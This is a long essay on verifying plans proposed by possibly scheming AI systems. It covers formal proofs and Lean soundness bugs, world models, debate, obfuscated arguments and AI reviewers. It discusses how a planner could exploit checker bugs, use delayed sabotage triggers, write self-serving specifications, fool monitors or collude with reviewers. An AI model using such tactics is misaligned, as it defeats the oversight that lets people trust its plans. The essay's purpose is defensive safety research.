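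Claims can also go beyond what the certificate proves. In early December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also assert that there are infinitely many, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) distinguishes that claim from the one Lean checked. A government would likewise have to treat a planner's predictions as unproved wherever they go beyond the formal statement.

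### Faults in the checkers

All this assumes that the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a false proof. In the summer of 2026 people, often with help from AI, found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs.

The release notes of Lean (2026) for July 22 describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any theorem approved. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Six days later, Lean announced a fix for another kernel bug, which did get past comparator.

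A fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, had revealed the second bug. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on July 25. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, where skybrian posted long extracts from the official postmortem, explains that the fake proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that a different programmer had written in a different language. The two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect a certain expression, and in that place the proof had an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the Lean bug was reported.

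A third case shows how the trusted part of a system can grow unnoticed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof a few lines long that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. On request, Lean can run compiled code and accept the result as an axiom, which means people must also trust the compiler. For one operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from the logical definition. The security firm used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's kernel wasn't at fault, and a command that lists a proof's assumptions would have shown the extra axiom.

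These bugs are a minor concern for ordinary mathematics, because an honest author is very unlikely to hit one by accident, let alone two that work together. A scheming planner would search for them, and the Collatz case suggests that current models can already help with the search. The sensible response is to run the latest versions of several independent checkers, reject any proof with unusual axioms, and keep the planner from learning exactly which checkers will be used. These measures make a false acceptance much less likely than it would be with a human reader, though still possible.

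### What can be proved about a patch

Suppose the patching plan is for a pump controller that copies each incoming message into a 64-byte space without checking its length. An attacker can send a longer message and overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. The planner's patch makes the controller reject messages longer than 64 bytes.

The specification needs two clauses. The first is that the patched controller never writes outside the 64 bytes. Engineers can demand a proof of this for every possible message, which testing could not provide. The second is that for every message of up to 64 bytes, the patched controller does exactly what the old one did. Without the second clause, a patch that ignores all messages, including the command to stop the pump, would meet the specification. Checking this clause is translation validation again, with the old code as the source program, so people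 don't have to describe everything the controller does.

The second clause also preserves every other flaw in the old code. The clause is no use for repairs meant to change the controller's behaviour, such as adding a password, where somebody has to describe the new behaviour from scratch. Response time is harder still, because engineers need an accurate model of the processor and everything else that runs on it to prove that the pump stops within a tenth of a second.

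Omissions of this sort have already occurred in software whose developers were trying to do everything right. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, an article shared by bumbledraven (2026), describes two faults in data-compression software that Lean had certified. One let an attacker halt the program, a possibility the specification didn't mention. The other was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs and that the proof assumed was correct.

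If the planner writes both the patch and its specification, it can choose a specification that a sabotaged patch satisfies. So the engineers have to write the specification, or at least understand every line of it. General rules help a great deal, because a team can write "no writes outside the allotted memory" once and require it of every patch. Rules about what a particular program is for can't be reused for other programs, and there may be a lot of programs. In November 2026 OpenAI announced an automated pipeline that had found, validated and written patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel alone.

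AI could draft the specifications, and it is getting better at similar work in mathematics. *Sage* (Zhang, 2026) describes the usual failures, which are statements that Lean accepts as well formed but that omit a condition, change a bound, or are true only because they have no content. The Sage system, which criticises and corrects its own drafts, produced a faithful statement within four attempts for 87.4% of 175 olympiad problems, compared with 19.4% for an earlier model. If that rate carried over to 948 patches, about 120 would have no faithful specification after four attempts, and somebody would still have to work out which ones. Sage's errors were also unintentional, and mathematicians had worded the problems carefully.

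Specifications for software are also longer than those for theorems. The specification for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a correctness proof, takes about 4,900 lines to describe what about 8,700 lines of C should do. Reading it instead of the code saves much less work than reading nine lines instead of 199 pages.

*PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a tool that stops to ask the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, on the grounds that only the author knows what it should mean. For a pump controller, the people to ask are the operators, who may know things nobody has written down, such as that the standby pump needs eight seconds to start.

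## Checking what a plan will do in the world

Suppose the operators have mentioned the eight seconds, the engineers have written them into the specification, and every patch has passed its proof. The government then knows a great deal about its software, but much less about what will happen when 10,000 sites install it. Checking any plan means finding out whether its steps work as described, whether they bring about the goal, and what else they cause.

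In the patching plan, a step works if the patched controller rejects an overlong message and otherwise behaves as before. Formal proof can establish much of this. The plan's goal is to leave attackers with fewer ways in, and even perfect patches could fail to achieve this if most attackers were using stolen passwords. Side effects might include a pump that fails to restart, or repair crews so busy with patches that they neglect a leaking water main. Checkers know where to look for evidence about the steps and the goal because both are in the plan, but a harmful side effect may involve something that isn't.

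### The thirteenth-century reader

In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that people can't tell from an AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world that people only partly know. A plan for a pivotal act would also rely on facts the planner has discovered and people haven't. He argues that if people could foresee every effect of the plan, the planner would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

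Yudkowsky compares this with showing someone in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on laws of physics that nobody knew then. He uses the example to explain how an AI might manipulate human minds, but it applies equally to plans.

However, the thirteenth-century reader could get someone to build the machine and then feel the air. A trial can show that a plan reaches its goal even if nobody understands why, but it is less useful for finding side effects. Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators, and air conditioners later used them too. Engineers understood these machines well, but nobody knew that CFCs destroy the ozone layer until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked it out in 1974.

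Yudkowsky's argument is also weaker for plans that are hard to find only because there are many possibilities to search, such as a list of 20 compatible patches. A planner can find such a plan without knowing anything about the world that its checkers don't.

### The question nobody asked

Wentworth describes a scenario in which a plan does exactly what its user wanted. Someone asks a future language model, GPT-N, to design a cheap fusion generator that an amateur could build in a garage. The design works, the user puts it online, and soon the world has plenty of clean power. But the user never asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to mention the risk. Now anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon in a garage, and nobody can withdraw the design.

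One commenter objected that the story is about misuse of a dangerous technology rather than a misaligned AI. That may be so, but a plan check is supposed to judge what the plan will lead to, so it would fail if it missed the problem, even if GPT-N wasn't scheming.

Similarly, a reviewer of the patching plan could confirm that every patch fixes its vulnerability without asking whether attackers could use the patches to build exploits.

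The user could ask the AI which questions to ask. With an honest planner this would probably help a lot, and asking "What could go wrong if I publish this?" might have revealed the bomb. Wentworth argues that the user still has to judge the answer. If the AI says that the design can't become a bomb and gives ten pages of reasons, a user who can't assess them is hardly better off. And a single piece of malicious advice could do damage that leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

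Still, a good list of questions is easier to get than a good set of answers. If a scheming planner leaves the bomb off its list, the government can also ask other AI systems, retired operators and professional burglars, and only one of them has to think of it. Copies of the planner don't count as separate sources, because they may all leave out the same thing. Wentworth would rather have designers build safety in, as with table saws that stop when they touch skin, so that somebody thinks of the right questions once and users don't have to think of them every time. A standing list of questions for all plans would partly achieve this, but it would miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and somebody would still have to find the answers.

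### World model, specification and verifier

One way to find answers that don't depend on the planner's word is to calculate them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving AI systems the sort of safety guarantee that society expects of aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their approach has three parts:

- The *world model* describes how the world works, so that people can use it to predict what a given output from the AI would lead to.
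- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI, or its output, meets the specification according to the world model. If it can't find a proof, it may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. A world model lets the proof also cover the effects of those outputs on the world. As with any certificate, the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the AI works or what its goals are.

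Suppose a full water tower holds 1,000 cubic metres and supplies a district with a hospital. The specification requires that the tower never runs dry. According to the world model, the district never uses more than 200 cubic metres an hour. The plan stops the pumps for at most three hours, including the time to restore the old software if the patch fails. In three hours the district can use at most 600 cubic metres, so the hospital keeps its water. The verifier reaches this conclusion without a forecast of how much water people will actually use.

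The conclusion depends on the figure of 200, which a large fire could push up. Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect such doubts, and they give a formula for this. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee covering n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day, the guarantee has at least a 99.9% chance of holding for one day, but that lower bound falls to about 69% for a year.

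"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can combine several kinds. For instance, a system that runs a water supply could use a strict model of the pumps and a loose one of the people who use the water.

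### Can anyone model enough of the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the lander's software, but nobody had proved that the lander would reach the ground intact. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

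Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

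Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This second argument doesn't help a government much, because the accurate model might exist only inside the planner, in a form nobody can read.

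*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a better answer. A model, like the figure of 200 cubic metres, can be vague as long as it is never wrong in the dangerous direction. A laboratory could rule out a dangerous virus without simulating a patient. It could compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that may be acceptable.

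The same reply describes a safeguard for when the model turns out to be wrong. An advanced controller that nobody fully trusts runs the system, and a monitor predicts what will happen a couple of steps ahead. If the system is about to reach a state from which a simpler, trusted controller couldn't bring it back to safety, the trusted controller takes over. The predictions need to be reliable only over a short period, but the safeguard works only where a safe fallback exists.

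The co-author considers these methods suitable for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people decide to do. The patching plan involves both sorts of problem, because engineers understand pumps and tanks well but nobody has a reliable model of the attackers. The cautious choice is to assume that attackers may do anything they are able to do. They could then break into unpatched sites on the first day, so no gradual roll-out can satisfy the rule that attackers never get in. The government would have to accept a weaker rule, such as a limit on how many hospitals could lose water at once.

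### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical world with mathematical guarantees of safety, and it has changed direction twice since then.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme dropped a plan to fund a specialised AI team. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools for modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA later cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications. Projects from the first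 round, such as one on supply chains for medicines, could finish.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director, writes in its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that an early international agreement to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. She still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, before or after the programme ends in late 2027.

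The new focus makes sense because the threat from AI-assisted hacking is urgent, and researchers can test security software quickly. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the connections of power grids and water systems. But the new focus also means the programme will provide less evidence, at least for now, about a plan's physical effects. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will have to trust the specifications and assumptions above all, and the programme is funding better ways for people to examine them.

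### A good picture of a bad outcome

Even an accurate prediction can mislead if it covers only what people will observe. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. To check a plan the AI has proposed, people use a model to predict what the cameras will show afterwards. The predicted picture shows the diamond in its place, but it would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and stuck a photograph of it in front of the camera.

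The model's internal state may well represent the theft, since the model has to work out where the picture comes from. Developers could train a second component, which the report calls a reporter, to read that state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", but they can supply correct answers only for situations that people understand. In all of those, a reporter that passes on what the model's state represents gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person looking at the pictures would believe. Training therefore can't select for the first kind, and the two first give different answers when somebody has fooled the cameras. Christiano, Cotra and Xu try many ways of training a reporter of the first kind and describe a way that each could fail.

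In the patching plan, the control room screens play the role of the pictures. A planner might correctly predict that they will show normal pressure for a year, but they would show this whether the patches worked or let an intruder control both the pressure and the readings. The company can add mechanical gauges and ask the hospital to phone if the taps run dry. These make deception harder because an intruder has more to fake, but the company still can't learn from them what the planner knows.

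### An AI that only estimates harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI that predicts harm and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using this "Scientist AI" as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The guardrail would be a plan check if it were applied to a whole plan instead of a single action.

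*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train such a predictor. The method starts by converting the training data. If a website claims that a pump is safe, the converted data record only that the website made the claim. Measurements and proved theorems appear as plain facts. Users can then ask whether the pump is safe, rather than what people would say about it. The training rewards the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for the consequences of its predictions, so it has no direct incentive to learn to steer events.

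The authors prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe on purpose, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they argue that such predictors are extremely rare. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, a player who moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning. The comparison works only if training doesn't favour dangerous predictors, so the authors also need assumptions about training.

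An honest predictor can still be unsure which theory of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) considers relying on the most pessimistic theory. Suppose nine equally plausible theories give a roll-out a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, while a tenth gives it 20%. The average is about 2%, so a government with a 5% limit would go ahead if it used the average, but not if it used the most pessimistic theory. The true risk is no higher than the pessimistic figure as long as the correct theory is among the ten. However, one far-fetched theory can block almost any plan, so somebody has to decide which theories are plausible enough to count.

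This largely moves the need for trust from the planner to the predictor. The government would have to trust the data, the training and the people who define harm. The 2026 paper sets requirements for converting the data but doesn't provide a finished method. It also excludes harm from honest mistakes, and its guarantee is relative to what the data support. An honest predictor with the chemical knowledge of 1930 could still have approved CFCs. Accuracy on ordinary questions wouldn't be enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, points out that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use, since errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans.

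The planner might also search for plans that the predictor misjudges. When someone asked Bengio how the predictor would fit into a larger system, he said that designers would need to make sure AI agents don't exploit such weaknesses. He claims that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor won't make wrong predictions with high confidence, so people can stay safe by rejecting every plan for which its prediction is uncertain. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem of the diamond, since the predictor might contain information about the theft and still answer "unknown".

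Trusting the predictor instead of the AI that proposed the plan would have real advantages. Its training process is open to inspection, there is no known reason it would lie, and a government could use it to check many plans. But showing that the predictor works requires validating an AI, the slow job that checking plans was supposed to avoid. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

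### Pilots, stages and ways back

A government can also try the plan on a small scale and watch what happens. The patching plan already includes tests on copies of the systems, a few pilot sites and a way to restore the old version. The tests and pilots are good at revealing faults that appear quickly, at a single site, in something that people measure. If a patch stops one pump in five from starting, the first ten sites will probably show it.

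Rarer faults can go undetected. Suppose the government picks 100 sites at random and none has an outage. The true failure rate could still be 3%, because at that rate all 100 sites would avoid an outage about one time in twenty. Across 10,000 sites, a 3% rate would mean 300 outages.

A larger pilot reduces this uncertainty, but some effects, such as the loss of independent backups, don't appear in a pilot of any practical size. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 starts for unrelated reasons will fail together about once in 10,000 starts, but if they share a faulty patch, they could fail together once in 100. A pilot that patches only one pump in each pair would never reveal this.

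People may also change their behaviour once the roll-out is large enough to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a self-driving car's safety record could stop being a good guide to its future safety if other drivers began to drive more aggressively around it. Attackers might similarly ignore a patch on 100 sites but look for a new way in once 9,000 have it. Sabotage can also be set to start on a date, on a command or after a certain number of installations, and a scheming planner would prefer a trigger that no pilot will set off.

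Several large organisations had serious outages within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that officials and companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Two of the outages are relevant to the patching plan.

On November 11, Microsoft's email and other workplace tools failed around the world. The company traced the trouble partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to deploy over the summer. The defect came to light when a server upgrade went wrong. The outage shows that a fault can go unnoticed through months of use until a later change triggers it. It isn't evidence against AI-written patches, since Microsoft said that AI wasn't involved and didn't say what the fix was for.

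The other case is closer to the running example. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and an alert in October led to urgent calls for updates. On November 17 a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the alert had caused some systems, including at the NSA, to "not come back up" as expected. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, but only Clayton's connects the outage to the flaws AI had helped to find.

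If Clayton is right, the patches could have caused the outage even if they contained no errors, because installing them meant taking systems down. A proof about the code wouldn't have shown that problem, but a rehearsal on an exact copy of the systems might have, if the agency had one.

The outage also shows that operators can't always restore the old version, since a machine that won't start can't easily go back to its earlier state. Even when an operator restores the old software, doing so reopens the security hole, and by then attackers may have had weeks to study the patch.

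## Plans too long or unfamiliar for people to audit

Proofs, forecasts and pilots each cover part of a plan, and people have to read the rest. Their audit can fail even if the planner is honest and the readers are competent. The plan may have too many steps to check, its steps may be sound individually but interfere with one another, or it may depend on concepts that the readers lack.

### Why a careful audit can fail

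If the patching plan contains 6,000 patches and an engineer needs half a day to review each one, the full review takes 3,000 working days. That is 12 years for one engineer but about three months for a team of 50. Length alone is therefore mostly a problem of money and staff, provided the team can divide the work and stay attentive.

Dividing the review among engineers makes interactions between patches harder to see. Say a pump controller waits up to three seconds for a sensor's answer, which normally takes half a second. One patch cuts the limit to one second to give attackers less time to interfere. Another makes the sensor sign its answers, which adds 0.6 seconds. Either patch is harmless alone, but with both installed the answer takes 1.1 seconds, so the controller shuts down the pump. Two engineers who each reviewed one patch would both approve. A set of 6,000 patches contains about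 18 million pairs. Most pairs involve unrelated machines, but the team needs a reliable map of what depends on what before it can ignore them. Some faults also need three or more patches to occur.

Extra staff don't help if nobody has the right concepts. Barnes and Christiano (2020) point out in *Debate update* that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even though they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts keep the argument short, and the expert trusts those concepts because of long experience. An experienced waterworks operator may know from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail. An AI planner that has learnt from millions of cyberattacks might choose the order of a roll-out on similar grounds.

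When a planner's reasons rely on unfamiliar concepts, translating them into familiar terms can add too many steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge may be too long for the AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is quite short.

### The referees who gave up

Mathematics has a well-documented case of people trying to audit a proof that was too long. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. The proof had 300 pages of text and three computer programs, one of which had to establish nearly a thousand inequalities.

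Twelve referees worked for years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture until they "became exhausted and quit", as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The full proof was published nearly eight years after its submission, and the referees never certified all of it. They had checked many individual claims in detail, found them essentially correct, and become strongly convinced that the approach worked, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015).

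Spot checks like these are good at revealing sloppy work but often miss a single flaw. If only one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a referee who checks 100 steps at random will miss it nine times out of ten.

Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalise the proof so that a computer could check every step. The team finished in 2014, after about 20 work years and half a million lines of code. It corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the most technically challenging part. The theorem held, but Hales and colleagues say they formalised a rewritten proof and can't vouch for the original.

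The rewriting also shows how much the length of an audit depends on the concepts used. As Hales spelled out more details, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different way of dividing the space around the balls, which made the text much shorter but gave the computer more cases to work through. A planner might also shorten a plan by introducing a new concept, but readers would first have to learn the concept and check that it does what the planner says.

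### Five experts and 1,147 pages

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for its new results, and five of them formed a committee for this proof. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

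The committee began with the version in Lean rather than by reading them. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether its definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By November 25, 30 days after the announcement, they had finished with OpenAI's first submission, and it had passed. This was so much faster than the review of Hales's proof because a computer had already checked the steps.

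Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) made two criticisms of OpenAI's submission in their statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. The submission also failed to give proper credit to the earlier work it builds on.

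A government should take the first criticism seriously. The proof was sound and nobody has suggested any intent to deceive, but the accompanying test would not have settled the question. It took specialists to notice this and write a better test.

The committee had kept the material private during its review, which caused a good deal of controversy. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but it believes the wider physics community should decide on such a policy. On November 25 it therefore released everything else OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed. The people checking a patching plan could face similar pressure to let operators start before the check is complete.

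A month of five experts' time is also a lot for one result. OpenAI's earlier October release contained 722 papers, and by November 12 nobody had systematically tested the Lean code that came with many of them, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

### Letting two AIs argue

If people can't read a whole plan, AI might help them find the part worth reading. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods, often AI-assisted, that let people judge work they could not judge unaided. One of the best-studied is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner.

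Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by checking the version, without having read the program.

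If each round of debate halves the disputed part, 20 rounds narrow a million-step plan to a single step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial-time checks could settle any question in PSPACE. That class includes the STRIPS planning problems that Bylander studied, so in theory a person with limited time could judge questions as hard as those planning problems.

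Perfect debaters, however, have unlimited computing power and always find the flaw if there is one. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in both roles, mostly on physics problems. They blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make a vague claim early and choose its meaning later. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of the claim and let the opponent question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

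### A flaw that nobody can find

One tactic defeated them. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Splitting each range again doesn't help the opponent.

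Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge might well see through this particular example, but the trick was harder to recognise in their physics debates. A dishonest debater would choose a supporting claim that was probably true if the answer was right and had about an even chance of being true otherwise, treat it as established, and repeat. Honest arguments also had many steps that all had to hold. In both cases the judge saw a complicated argument, one debater who thought it was sound, and another who suspected a mistake but couldn't locate it.

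Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. If one wrong step in a 1,000-step argument ruins the conclusion, checking 50 steps at random finds that step only 5% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the same check finds a wrong step in a failed argument more than 99% of the time.

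The government should prefer a plan in which a bad patch affects one waterworks over a plan in which it brings down the whole network, even if the second plan looks better. The first plan is safer if something goes wrong and much easier to audit.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address obfuscation by changing the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Another answer is to demand a complete explanation of every step in advance, but that explanation would again be too long for people to audit.

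In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover defends an answer by splitting it into a few smaller claims. The estimator assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities, marks it as too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. After the last round, a person judges a claim simple enough to check directly. The prover scores points for showing that the estimator was wrong, with more points for bigger errors. It also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's opening estimate.

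Suppose the prover splits a false answer into ten claims, nine true and one false, and neither side knows which is false. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that at least one is false. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, and the estimate will then be off by only ten percentage points, so the prover can't gain much by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

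Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy a dishonest prover might use, some estimator with not much more computing power can keep the prover's average score low. An honest prover can do better if it knows the answer to every smaller claim that could come up and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

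The method works poorly for plans in which every step must succeed. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a score of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. If a million steps must all succeed and the prover splits them in half each time, ρ is 2 and d is 20, so the guaranteed score is about one two-millionth of a point. Distinguishing that from zero takes so much computing that the method saves nothing over checking every step. Splitting into more parts at a time increases another factor in the estimator's work, 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

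The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. A plan check should err in this direction. But the guarantee concerns average performance over many questions, and a government will carry out a nationwide plan only once. A planner that was honest about nearly everything could satisfy the theorem and still be dishonest about that plan.

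The paper is a small example of how hard long arguments are to audit. The way an earlier preprint defined stability caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and fixed it.

### What happens with human judges

Most experiments on debate use language models as judges, but a few have used people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to answer questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Judges who heard two human experts argue for different answers were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for those who heard a single expert who was wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters for a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither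 the story nor a debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19, a harder setting because many of the judges already had strong opinions. Judges were again more accurate with two opposing AI advisers than with one. The opposing advisers helped even judges who started out sceptical of mainstream science, though less than they helped the others.

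These results are encouraging, but the judges mostly lacked information that they would have understood immediately, so a debater could win by quoting the right sentence from the story. No single quotation can show that 6,000 patches work together. A large plan is therefore more like Barnes and Christiano's physics problems, where debate had difficulties.

### Training an AI to be easy to check

A developer can also train the planner to write so that weaker readers can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. In one role, a larger model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in another, for wrong solutions that it accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier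 on the results and repeated the process.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and people with little time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check, but the model trained to write readable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy.

A government might accept that trade-off for routine patches, but it is less attractive when the planner can barely do the task. The method also needs problems with known answers, so that the trainers can tell helpful solutions from deceptive ones, and nobody has such answers for national roll-outs.

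### AI reviewers

If people are too slow to review a plan, other AI systems can do most of the reading. Yudkowsky expects this to fail once the systems are sufficiently capable. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that AIs able to reason about each other's code could coordinate, so a planner and its reviewer would in effect act as a single agent. The reviewer would then approve a plan with a serious flaw, while raising enough small objections to look diligent.

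Christiano thinks this puts too much weight on what the AI systems want. Developers can use training to select for reviewers that compete, for instance by searching until they find one that raises compelling objections to another system's proposals. This works best for flaws that people can confirm once someone points them out. If a reviewer lets a flaw pass and nobody else discovers it, training can't correct the reviewer for it.

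An AI reviewer can also favour a plan without colluding with the AI that proposed it. Language models that judge written answers tend to prefer longer ones, and their verdict can depend on which answer they read first. They also tend to favour their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models scored their own summaries of news articles higher than others that people considered equally good. A reviewer might even prefer its own plan to a better one written by people.

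This bias matters most when the reviewer is built from the same model as the planner, and such a reviewer may also share the planner's blind spots. Using models from different developers should help. Hiding who wrote the plan may not be enough, because the models in the study could often recognise their own writing. Engineers can measure how much of the problem remains by mixing in plans with planted flaws and counting how many of those flaws the reviewer reports.

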